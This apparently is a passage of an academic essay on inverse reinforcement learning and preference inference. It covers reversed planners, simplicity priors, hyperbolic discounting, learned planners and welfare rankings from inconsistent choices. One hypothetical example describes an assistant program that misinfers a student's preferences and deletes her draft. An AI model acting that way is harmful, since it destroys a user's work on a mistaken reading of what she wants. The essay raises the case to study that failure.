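An observer can't tell from a violation alone what caused it. The reward may have changed, or the observer may be wrong about the transitions, the discount factor or how the agent chooses. Allowing a different reward in every environment could restore the fit, but then any value function would fit each environment again.

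He could instead include the noise in the description of the state, so that a noisy road and a quiet road can have different rewards. This is sensible, but he can then no longer learn anything about the quiet road from the walker's choices during the diversion. To separate the effect of the noise from that of the destination, he would need to see her choose when there is a diversion without noise, or noise without a diversion.

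## When the agent's decision procedure is also unknown

The observer who watched the walker during the diversion could calculate her rewards only because he knew how she turned rewards into choices. Observers seldom know this about real people. Someone who keeps taking a noisy road may like it, or she may take it out of habit and never have considered the park. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn about an agent's reward when he also doesn't know her planner, which is how she turns rewards into choices.

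The observer does not know the agent's decision procedure, but he knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, so further observation would teach him nothing. The policy gives one action in each state, and a reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner represents the decision procedure and can be any function from reward functions to policies. The observer looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π, and hopes that R is what the agent wants.

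### Every reward fits some planner

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π for every reward function. So if our drinker takes coffee every morning, she may love coffee, hate it or care only about the colour of the tin, because each of these rewards produces that behaviour under some planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple pairs that fit any policy:

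- The *indifferent* planner always returns π, and its partner is a reward of 0 for everything.
- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Its partner is the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to all others. The greedy planner therefore picks π's action everywhere.
- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is −R_π, which gives −1 to π's action and 0 to the others, so it also picks π's action everywhere.

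Suppose our drinker takes coffee when the lid is on the tin and tea when it is off. On the first interpretation, she wants nothing and follows a routine. On the second, she is perfectly rational and wants coffee with the lid on and tea with it off. On the third, she hates both of these choices and always does whatever she hates most.

The third pair is an example of a general trick. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if the pair (p, R) fits the policy, the *reversed pair* (−p, −R) does too. For example, if the drinker's behaviour fits a slightly forgetful coffee-lover, it also fits someone who hates coffee but is very bad at avoiding it, and succeeds only on the mornings when the coffee-lover would have forgotten to drink it.

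### What a helper could lose

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. A helper's *regret* is the difference between the best total reward available and the total it obtains, measured by the agent's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for a related problem. Under this bound, whatever policy the helper follows, its regret for some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

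The proof uses only a reward function R and its negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best policy earns H, the worst earns L and the helper's policy earns V. The helper's regret is then H − V. Under −R all the totals change sign, so the best policy earns −L, the helper's earns −V, and its regret is V − L. The two regrets add up to H − L, so at least one of them is at least half of that. If we choose R to make H − L as large as possible, H − L is the largest possible regret, so the helper's regret is at least half the maximum under at least one of R and −R.

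Suppose a helper has to serve coffee or tea, and one is worth 1 to the drinker and the other −1. Serving the wrong drink gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever drink she likes, and no other method can guarantee less. Watching her make her own drinks doesn't help, because both reward functions fit everything she does.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

One objection is that these explanations are silly and a good observer would choose a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has three steps.

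A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. Short instructions also turn the policy into each of the three simple pairs. To calculate R_π, for instance, a program only has to check whether an action is the one π would take. Each of these three pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than any other pair that fits, including the simplest.

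Suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits the drinker's behaviour has 1,000,000 bits, and the two conversions need 100 bits each. The indifferent pair then needs at most 1,000,200 bits. If a sensible account of her tastes and habits needs 1,010,000 bits, a rule that favours shorter programs will favour the view that she wants nothing over that account.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the drinker's true planner and reward function, while every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions add at most a small amount c to the length. They acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition. This is a gap in the argument, but perhaps not one the observer can use, because the observer would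 already have to know the right answer to design a language that gives it a short program.

In a reasonable language, a pair and its reversal also differ in length by at most c, though they need not be equally probable. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve the probability for each additional bit, so a ten-bit difference would make the shorter one about 1,000 times as likely as the other. But the argument gives no reason to expect the shorter one to be true. An instruction to search for the best action is about as long as an instruction to search for the worst.

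Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to state, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what she will pay for wine less. People's judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and even one person's can depend on how the question is worded, so an account of her biases seems to contain information that is not in her behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, the observer still can't use simplicity to single out the reasonable pair, because it would only be about as simple as the silly ones.

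Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty for complex reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is 0 everywhere. A penalty for complex planners favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude both, but it could still allow a pair that treats the agent as indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because running the indifferent planner takes about as long as running the policy itself.

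### One planner for every environment

A coherence constraint might let us infer preferences where simplicity can't. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) assumes that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. A planner here takes an environment as well as a reward function and returns a policy.

This excludes some of the silly explanations. Suppose the walker takes the park path to the café, and takes the road once the council has rerouted the paths so that the road leads there instead. If her reward function is the same in both environments, the greedy planner would make her choose the same path both times, so it no longer fits. The indifferent planner does fit, because it can return a different policy for each environment. To exclude it, the observer needs to see her behave differently in the same environment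 when she wants different things, such as going to the library on days when she has a book to return. (If he lets her reward function vary freely from day to day, though, the greedy planner fits again.)

No amount of such evidence rules out the reversed pair, because −p(−R) = p(R) holds in each environment separately. If a planner and a reward function explain what the walker does in a thousand environments, their reversals do too. Shah and colleagues point out that someone who perfectly maximises her reward looks exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative.

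Tasks with known rewards can distinguish between explanations that otherwise fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose the observer offers the walker £20 to reach the library within ten minutes, and is confident she wants the money. If she hurries there, he can reject the reversed planner, which would have made her avoid earning the money. If she uses the same planner on her ordinary walks, he can tell that she goes to the café because she likes it.

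However, he started with the belief that she wanted money, rather than inferring it from her behaviour on this task, and he relied on the two kinds of walk being similar enough to share a planner. Shah and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. An alternative is to assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want.

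Most papers on inverse reinforcement learning make a version of this second assumption without discussing it. In the exponential rule, for example, α is positive by convention. For a single choice, reversing the signs of α and all the values leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the convention rules out the reversed pair.

### Specifying the biases in advance

An observer could also list the biases people are likely to have and infer which combination of biases and preferences best explains the behaviour. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the discount rate. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

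Suppose k is 1, and a woman starts five steps from a vegetarian café. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop after three steps. A doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café 10, before discounting. At the start, the café's discounted value is 10/6, or about 1.67, and the doughnut's is 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut's value is 6 and the café's is 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her *naive*, because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A *sophisticated* agent would foresee it and might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

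An observer who knows that she discounts in this way can use her walk to put bounds on how much she values the café. If a doughnut is worth 6, the café must be worth more than 9, or she would have planned to have a doughnut from the start, and less than 18, or she would have walked past the shop. An unbiased person who went to the doughnut shop would have revealed only that she preferred it to the café. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a rational agent avoids a hole whatever the rewards are, while an overoptimistic one risks the hole to reach the larger reward. A bias can therefore make behaviour more informative if the observer knows what the bias is.

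Evans and colleagues' program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and levels of randomness, given the agent's actions. In one test, an agent went to a doughnut shop on two trips and on a third took a long detour to the vegetarian café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as random.

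The researchers then compared the program's conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then judged explanations of a direct route that ended at the doughnut shop and of the detour to the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 31 people wrote explanations of the direct route and 40 wrote explanations of the detour, without seeing the earlier trips. The program's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched theirs, and both rankings put false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In the third, 54 per cent of the 50 people who saw the three trips thought the agent preferred the café.

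That last figure has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. The experiments also show only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's. They can't show that either set is correct, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement. The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it considers only agents that tend to choose what they value more, at least at the moment of choosing, which excludes reversed planners.

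If the list of possible biases omits the one a person has, an observer may infer the wrong preferences. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late. An observer who knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. A program designed to help her could then act on that conclusion and delete her draft so that she could write through the night again.

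### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated 12 kinds of agent in small grid mazes, including optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. They trained a neural network to imitate how each kind of agent plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour.

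One version learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. A second version had no known rewards. It assumed that the agents were close to optimal, so it first trained the planner to imitate an optimal one, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how often each method predicted an agent's actions after the walls had moved.

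| Method | True reward earned, all agents | True reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes agent with random errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, starts near optimal and adjusts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, adjusts from a random start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
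| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal agent | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The randomly initialised network predicted the optimal agent's actions best but learned almost nothing about the agent's reward function. This is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since errors in the planner and the reward function can cancel out. The exact planner predicted actions poorly but learned much more about the reward function. Its low prediction score may be partly because several actions were often equally good.

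Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact calculation with a network. That holds for the optimal agent and for most of the biased ones without random errors. But when an otherwise optimal agent made random errors, the exact planner earned 8.7 per cent, against 91.4 per cent for the network with known rewards. The exact planner's overall average was also lower than that of either learning method. All the agents were simulated, so the results don't show how well either approach would work on people.

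Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid modelling the planner. They train a program on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The behaviour need not be competent, or even an attempt at the task, as long as it indicates what the person wants, as a gesture towards a cup might. They prove that with enough data the method's inferences become as good as the behaviour allows, and the method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark.

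The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same source as the training examples. If people gesture differently at home than in the laboratory, the guarantee no longer applies. The method therefore depends on a coherence constraint as much as the earlier methods do, but this constraint links behaviour and reward directly, with no assumption about how people plan. The method also needs many examples in which somebody already knows the reward.

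### Planners that change

A single planner is also a poor description of someone who is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers a recommendation system whose user is still finding out which films he likes. Its first model of such a user is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the user's last choice was his favourite will do nearly as well as the user himself. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much he likes each option. If he settles on thrillers, the observer may be unable to tell whether he likes comedies almost as much or finds them unbearable.

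In the second model, the user's choices gradually approach the exponential rule, with a known level of randomness. The observer can then calculate how much the user likes each kind of film from how often he picks it, given some fixed total for all the rewards. The estimates become more accurate as the user learns. Both models let the planner change but restrict what it can become. Both also exclude reversed planners from the start, because the user must eventually do well by his own standards.

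The observer needs to know the level of randomness for the same reason the walker's observer needed to know λ. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives an example from competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake can behave identically to a careless player with a lot at stake.

Comparing a person's choices can still show when she was more careful. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that first watches a person's unguided demonstrations, then draws her attention to features she seems to have neglected and asks for more demonstrations. The method assumes the same reward throughout but treats the later demonstrations as more reliable. If we assume the same level of randomness before and after the request, and her choices between two options imply a reward gap of 1 before it and 2 after it, she was twice as consistent afterwards.

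*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes setting the level of rationality separately for each response when human judgements are used to train language models. Some earlier methods gave less weight to every judgement in a situation that tends to cause bias, even judgements by people who had avoided the bias. Methods that vary the level of rationality need a rule for setting it that doesn't depend on which answer the interpreter wants. Otherwise the interpreter could call any inconvenient judgement unreliable, and the assumption of a single reward function would exclude nothing.

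People can also depart from optimal behaviour in ways that aren't random. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate what a person fails to notice. A driver who passes very close to a cyclist may not care about cyclists or may not have seen this one, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would tend to infer that the driver doesn't care. They applied the method to driving situations from a dataset collected by the self-driving car company Waymo, but the drivers were trained programs.

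### Anchoring and taste

All these methods rely on assumptions about which departures from optimality count as mistakes. Stuart Armstrong calls these *normative assumptions*, because they distinguish between explanations that observation can't separate. He illustrates them with *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a person's estimate. In one experiment, people were reminded of the last digits of their social security numbers before making offers for goods, including chocolate, and those with high digits offered more.

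*Three anchorings* compares this with two other cases. People would probably pay less for the same chocolate if the seller was rude, and they pay different amounts for chocolates that taste different. In all three cases, changing one detail changes what people will pay. Most people would call the original case a bias and the taste case a preference, but they would disagree about the rude seller.

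*Anchoring vs taste* illustrates the contrast with a small model. An agent watches a film in which someone wonders what to pay for a chocolate bar and spins a wheel, which stops at either £0.01 or £100. The agent then says she would pay £1 for the bar herself after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another film, someone bites into the bar, showing whether it contains nuts. She offers £1 without nuts and £3 with them. The two patterns have the same form, so her offers alone can't show that one is a bias and the other a taste.

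Armstrong then supposes that we can look inside the agent and find two parts. A *modeller* identifies which facts matter and sends them to an *assessor*, which returns a price. The assessor also receives the film directly. In this agent, the modeller's output includes the nuts but never the number on the wheel. If we assume that facts missing from that output are irrelevant to the agent's reward, then anchoring is a bias and the agent's response to nuts is a matter of taste.

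Armstrong also describes a second agent that makes the same offers, but whose modeller mentions the number on the wheel and leaves out the nuts. Under the same assumption, this agent truly values chocolate more after seeing a high number and has an irrational bias about nuts. Armstrong accepts this conclusion but says he wouldn't call such an agent human.

*Humans interpreting humans* explains why. People largely agree about one another's motives. If someone turns red, shouts and punches you, nearly everyone, probably including him, will say he is angry with you. Armstrong argues that evolution gave people similar mental machinery for judging one another, which they also use to judge themselves. He therefore proposes another normative assumption, that one human's view of another's preferences and rationality is evidence of what they are. Lewis used his principles of humanity similarly to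 interpret Karl, but Armstrong relies on how people actually judge one another rather than on what it would be reasonable for Karl to want.

This seems a sensible assumption about people, and Armstrong claims only that such judgements are informative. But agreement that comes from shared machinery is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because a mistake in the machinery will affect everyone's judgement in the same way. Regret, which *Normative assumptions* suggests as another source of evidence, has a similar limitation. A person who regrets eating a doughnut has probably acted against some preference, but people can also regret a choice that was right for them.

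### Evidence from inside the agent

The modeller and the assessor suggest a more general objection. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns policies, but a person is a physical system, and evidence about how she produces her behaviour might distinguish between explanations that fit that behaviour equally well.

We need such evidence even without reversed planners. Rawat and Rust note that economists and machine-learning researchers often use the same exponential formula but explain the randomness differently. In many economic models, the agent always makes the best choice, and her behaviour looks random only because the observer can't see everything that affects it. When our coffee-lover takes tea 12 per cent of the time, she really wants tea on those mornings according to this view, and takes it by mistake according to the other. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues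 that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival that fits the same evidence but divides the agent into different parts.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what evidence from inside the agent might show. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been playing as if he had them. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that she will. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read the program she was running, we would see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were high or low.

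This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. A variable called "chance of winning" might store something else, and human brains don't have labelled variables.

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that simplicity can't distinguish a planner and a reward function from their reversals. A reader called Veedrac objected that this doesn't show it can't distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) replied that having a certain preference is a *stance*, an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. People instinctively adopt the same stance towards one another, so readily that it feels like a discovery. For an AI system without that instinct, treating everyone as fully rational might be simpler, and in Armstrong's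 view it would not be wrong.

A satnav shows what is right about this reply. It estimates how long each route will take and picks the one with the lowest estimate. We could say that it aims for short journeys, or that it aims for long ones and always fails. Inspecting the code can't settle which description is correct, because both fit it. The observer also needs a rule that connects physical facts to preferences, such as that a system wants the outcomes its calculations lead it to bring about.

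But the need for such a rule doesn't show that preferences are only a stance. We also need a rule to decide which brain states count as being asleep, and it is still a fact that someone is asleep. A mentalist could say that wanting something partly consists in tending to bring it about, given one's beliefs. On that view, no one could always seek bad outcomes and always fail to get them, so that isn't a rival hypothesis about anyone. Armstrong could correctly answer that this builds a normative assumption into the meaning of "wanting". The assumption would rule out the fully reversed planner, but the observer would still have to decide whether an apparent lapse, such as the stop at the doughnut shop, got the person what they wanted.

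## Explaining inconsistent behaviour

The woman who set off for the vegetarian café and stopped for a doughnut seemed to want different things at different points on her walk. An interpreter who knew how she discounted delayed rewards could explain the whole walk, but interpreters often don't know why someone's choices conflict. Suppose an office worker orders a snack a week ahead and picks an apple over a chocolate bar. When the snack trolley arrives, she is free to change her order, and she takes the chocolate.

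She had the same options both times and would eat the snack at the same moment, so no single ranking explains both choices unless one was a slip. An interpreter could treat chocolate ordered a week ahead and chocolate taken on the day as different outcomes, but then he could learn nothing from her orders about what she takes from the trolley. Possible explanations between these extremes are that she made an error, that her preference changed, that it depends on the circumstances, or that she never had a settled preference between the two snacks.

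### Four readings

An interpreter who suspects an error assumes that the person has one fixed ranking and that one of her choices departed from it, but he still has to decide which choice that was. If she ordered an apple and later chose chocolate, she may prefer apples and have given in to a craving, or she may prefer chocolate and have overestimated, when she ordered, how much she would feel like an apple. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give an example where the error is easier to identify. Some energy companies sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. It is fairly safe to call this a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs whatever anyone thinks of them, while nothing similar ranks apples and chocolate.

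When an agent who usually chooses apples over chocolate takes the chocolate, an interpreter can ask her whether it was a mistake. Grüne, in *Rational Causes*, a thesis on the concept of preference, suggests telling the agent that she acted against the preferences ascribed to her. If she agrees, that confirms the mistake. If she doesn't, the interpreter can look for outside interference, such as exhaustion, illness or drugs. If she took the chocolate because she was exhausted, she should go back to apples once she has rested. If she knows she has a weakness for chocolate, she should welcome an order that she can't change. But her answer may depend on when she is asked, since she may disown the chocolate after lunch and the apple when she is hungry.

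If her preference changed, she had one ranking before the change and another after it, and the constraint applies to each period separately. This explanation predicts that she will order chocolate next time. If she instead keeps ordering apples and swapping them for chocolate, ten weeks of this would require nineteen changes of preference, and the interpreter should probably look for another explanation.

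Grüne sets stricter conditions for this diagnosis. Economists often assume that tastes are stable for just as long as their study requires, which Grüne considers ad hoc. He proposes that we treat a ranking as stable unless we can find something that might have changed it. Before concluding that the office worker's preference has changed, the interpreter must rule out a mistake and outside interference, and check that he has described her options correctly. Perhaps her colleagues can see the order form, so ordering an apple also earns their approval. If the conflicts are systematic and a better theory is available, the theory of preference itself may be at fault. The interpreter should say that her preference changed only if none of these explanations applies and he can identify a possible cause.

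The cause is only secondary evidence that a preference has changed, because no known cause changes preferences reliably. Someone can walk past many billboards for a low-carbohydrate diet and still like bread as much as before. In the office worker's case, the cause might be an earlier choice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a survey of how preferences form and change, reports that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

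A change in one preference can force changes in others. Suppose the office worker used to rank apples above pears and pears above chocolate, and now prefers chocolate to apples. She can't keep both old preferences, since together they put apples above chocolate. If she still prefers apples to pears, she must now prefer chocolate to pears. If she still prefers pears to chocolate, she must now prefer pears to apples. Under Grüne's principle of *conservatism*, she should not give up preferences without a good reason. This principle allows either change, because she gives up only one of the two old preferences in each case. Grüne therefore adds a principle of *entrenchment*, which in the models of belief change that his theory follows means that people first give up what they hold less firmly. The interpreter can then offer her a pear to test his diagnosis. Grüne thinks predictions like this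 keep the diagnosis from being a mere excuse for behaviour that didn't fit.

If her preference depends on the circumstances, a fixed rule gives her ranking in each. For example, she might like chocolate better when she is hungry and apples better when she isn't. Suppose an apple has a utility of 6 if she is hungry when she eats it and 5 if she isn't, while chocolate has 10 and 2. A week ahead, she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she will be hungry. The apple has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.3 and the chocolate 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so she orders the apple. When the day comes, she is hungry and takes the chocolate. Her choices are consistent, because her utilities haven't changed and she has simply learned that she is hungry. She should order chocolate in advance whenever she thinks the chance of hunger is above 3/7, or about 0.43. She should also refuse an order that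 she can't change, whereas someone worried about giving in to a craving would want one.

People's hunger when they choose food can also affect their choice, even if they will eat it much later. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Some chose after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and the researchers varied the delivery time independently. For the same delivery time, workers picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon. Their hunger when choosing was hardly evidence of how hungry they would be in a week. An interpreter could test whether the office worker is like them by giving her the order form at four o'clock. She should order chocolate for next week if hunger at the moment of choice matters, but still order an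 apple if what matters is how soon she will eat the snack.

Finally, the office worker may have no settled preference between the two. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) gives the example of choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large flat near nature with a long one. Someone might care about space, nature and commuting time without having a precise view of how much extra commuting the larger flat is worth. Their choice could then depend on whether they have just had an annoying journey or seen pictures of the countryside in the estate agent's office. On this reading, the interpreter keeps the office worker's underlying desires fixed, such as those for health and pleasure, and also keeps fixed any preferences that those desires settle. For example, she will presumably always take a fresh apple over a bruised one.

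Having no settled preference differs from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between the apple and the chocolate, a slightly larger bar would make her prefer the chocolate. If she has no settled preference, there may be a range of bar sizes for which her desires don't determine which she should take. If her choice varied with the layout of the form, that would be further evidence that her preference isn't settled. Kanwal and Tran report that people's expressed preferences can depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. On this reading, the interpreter can predict her choices in the easy comparisons, but not much about how she will choose between apples and chocolate.

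### Ranking options only where choices agree

An interpreter who can't tell which reading is right could set aside the comparisons that vary and use only those that never do. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes this as a way for economists to judge what makes people better off. It describes each choice by the available options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that someone choosing on the person's behalf would treat as irrelevant. Examples include the time of the choice and the way a menu presents the options. By contrast, hunger while eating affects what a snack is like to eat, so it would be included in the description of the option.

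Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition that the interpreter counts as relevant to her welfare. The office worker chose the apple a week ahead and the chocolate on the day, with both available each time. Neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the method doesn't rank them.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of reversal and accept the result. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because she can only appreciate the reward properly in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel say that the choices alone can't settle which one to trust. An interpreter who wants a ranking has to exclude one of them. If he excludes the one she made on the day, the apple is unambiguously chosen over the chocolate.

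An observer would need a reason to exclude some of a person's choices. According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding choices made in conditions that impair someone's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out her decisions. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* uses a similar example about snacks and contrasts this method with one that trusts only choices people make after rational deliberation. To use that method, an observer needs evidence about how each choice came about.

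The interpreter can learn about other snacks even without excluding anything. Suppose the office worker values a snack at its taste plus d times its healthiness, where d is 1 when she orders ahead and 0.5 on the day.

| Snack | Taste | Healthiness | Value a week ahead | Value on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary apple | 5 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Riper apple | 7 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
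| Rice cake | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 |

Bernheim and Rangel prove that if she can face every menu under both conditions, one snack is unambiguously chosen over another exactly when she values the first more under both conditions. The ordinary apple and the chocolate therefore rank above the rice cake, and the riper apple ranks above all three. A caterer who can't tell whether she is better off with chocolate or an ordinary apple can still improve on both by buying riper apples.

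The resulting ranking may have gaps, but it can't be circular, as the drinker's purchases of coffee, tea and cocoa were. Bernheim and Rangel assume that the office worker takes something from every finite menu. If some snacks were ranked in a circle, whatever she took from a menu of all of them would contradict the ranking, because another snack on the menu would be ranked above it.

They also prove that no other method can rank more options without sometimes declaring that a person would have been better off with something she turned down. But deferring to her choices in this way means that each new circumstance can only remove comparisons from the ranking, whereas more evidence usually helps an interpreter narrow down someone's preferences. If she takes a rice cake just once when both the apple and the chocolate are available, neither will rank above it any longer.

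### Inferring a ranking from a model of distortion

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, make this criticism and propose a different method. They assume a person has one underlying ranking and that some mental process distorts it. A *distortion function* lists the rankings that someone with a given underlying ranking might display. The interpreter keeps every underlying ranking that could have produced all the observed rankings.

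Suppose the office worker is *satisficing*, meaning she goes down the list of snacks and takes the first one that is good enough, or the best available if none is. Her standard for good enough may vary from day to day. Suppose also that apples come before chocolate on both the order form and the trolley's menu. When she takes the apple, the interpreter learns only that it was good enough or that it was the better of two poor options. When she takes the chocolate, he learns that the apple was not good enough and that she ranks the chocolate higher. So if she is satisficing, she prefers chocolate.

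Now suppose the caterer puts the chocolate at the front of the trolley, and that displaying a snack prominently can only make her more likely to choose it. Her choice of chocolate may then be due to its position, but this can't explain why she chose the apple from a plain order form. If the display caused the conflict between her choices, she prefers apples.

Rubinstein and Salant also consider small errors, which can swap two options only if they are next to each other in the underlying ranking. If the only options are an apple and a chocolate bar, either underlying ranking could produce both choices. The interpreter can learn more if he also knows how she ranks crisps. On this model, if a displayed ranking puts one option above another with a third in between, the underlying ranking must have those two in the same order. Suppose she ranks the snacks apple, chocolate, crisps a week ahead,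 and chocolate, crisps, apple on the day. The day's ranking shows she really prefers chocolate to apples. If instead her rankings are apple, crisps, chocolate and then chocolate, apple, crisps, the earlier one shows she really prefers apples to chocolate.

The interpreter can test these models. Suppose the chooser takes the apple when only the chocolate is prominently displayed, and the chocolate when only the apple is prominently displayed. Display can't be the whole explanation, because it would have made each of these choices less likely. But satisficing and prominent display both fit her original choices, and they imply opposite preferences. Rubinstein and Salant would have the interpreter keep the rankings from every model he hasn't refuted, so for now he would keep both. Assuming a single underlying ranking helps him only to the extent that he knows what makes her choices depart from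 it.

A model of distortion can even overturn a comparison on which all her displayed rankings agree. Suppose that when she makes a mistake, she reverses the order of two snacks and all those between them. One day she ranks chocolate first, then biscuits, apples and dates. Another day she ranks dates first, then biscuits, apples and chocolate. Biscuits come above apples both times. Yet the only underlying rankings that fit are chocolate, apples, biscuits, dates and the same ranking with chocolate and dates swapped, and both put apples above biscuits. An interpreter would want good evidence that she makes such mistakes before using this model to choose snacks for her.

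### Preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong doubts that consistency can show which of a person's preferences are real. Preferences that seem to conflict can be consistent if they depend on the time of day, as in the example of the traveller's weekday trip. He thinks we call some preferences inconsistent only after deciding which others are real, and that we decide this by consulting *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences.

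His favourite film, for instance, depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods, and perhaps fewer very bad ones, but he wouldn't want to get rid of the changes altogether, so he doesn't regard his changing taste in films as a mistake. An interpreter who saw only his choice of films couldn't know this.

Armstrong also considers someone who wants a certain average amount of company each week. An interpreter could call this an error, on the grounds that people either want company or they don't. He could also accept it as a real preference about an average, or treat it as a side effect of a deeper preference, such as wanting to feel connected to others. Each approach is sometimes right, but he can take any of them too far. If he treats too many preferences as errors, the person ends up with no real preferences. If he accepts too many as real, every quirk and mood swing becomes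 something to preserve. If he explains too many as side effects, he reduces the person's life to a few simple quantities, such as pleasure, and might conclude that she would do just as well without friends if she had enough delicious food.

For example, the interpreter could ask the office worker whether she would like to lose her craving for chocolate. If she would, that is a reason to treat choosing chocolate as a lapse. If she says that she enjoys giving in now and then, she may simply want to eat apples most of the time and chocolate occasionally, which fits her choices quite well. However, people's meta-preferences can also be inconsistent. If after lunch she wants to lose the craving, but at four o'clock she wants to keep it, the interpreter has the same problem as before.

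### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues question whether a consistent ranking always exists. They criticise what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. Its supporters often attribute the mistakes to limited attention, information, intelligence or self-control. They assume, without much argument, that someone without these limits would make the same choice in every context.

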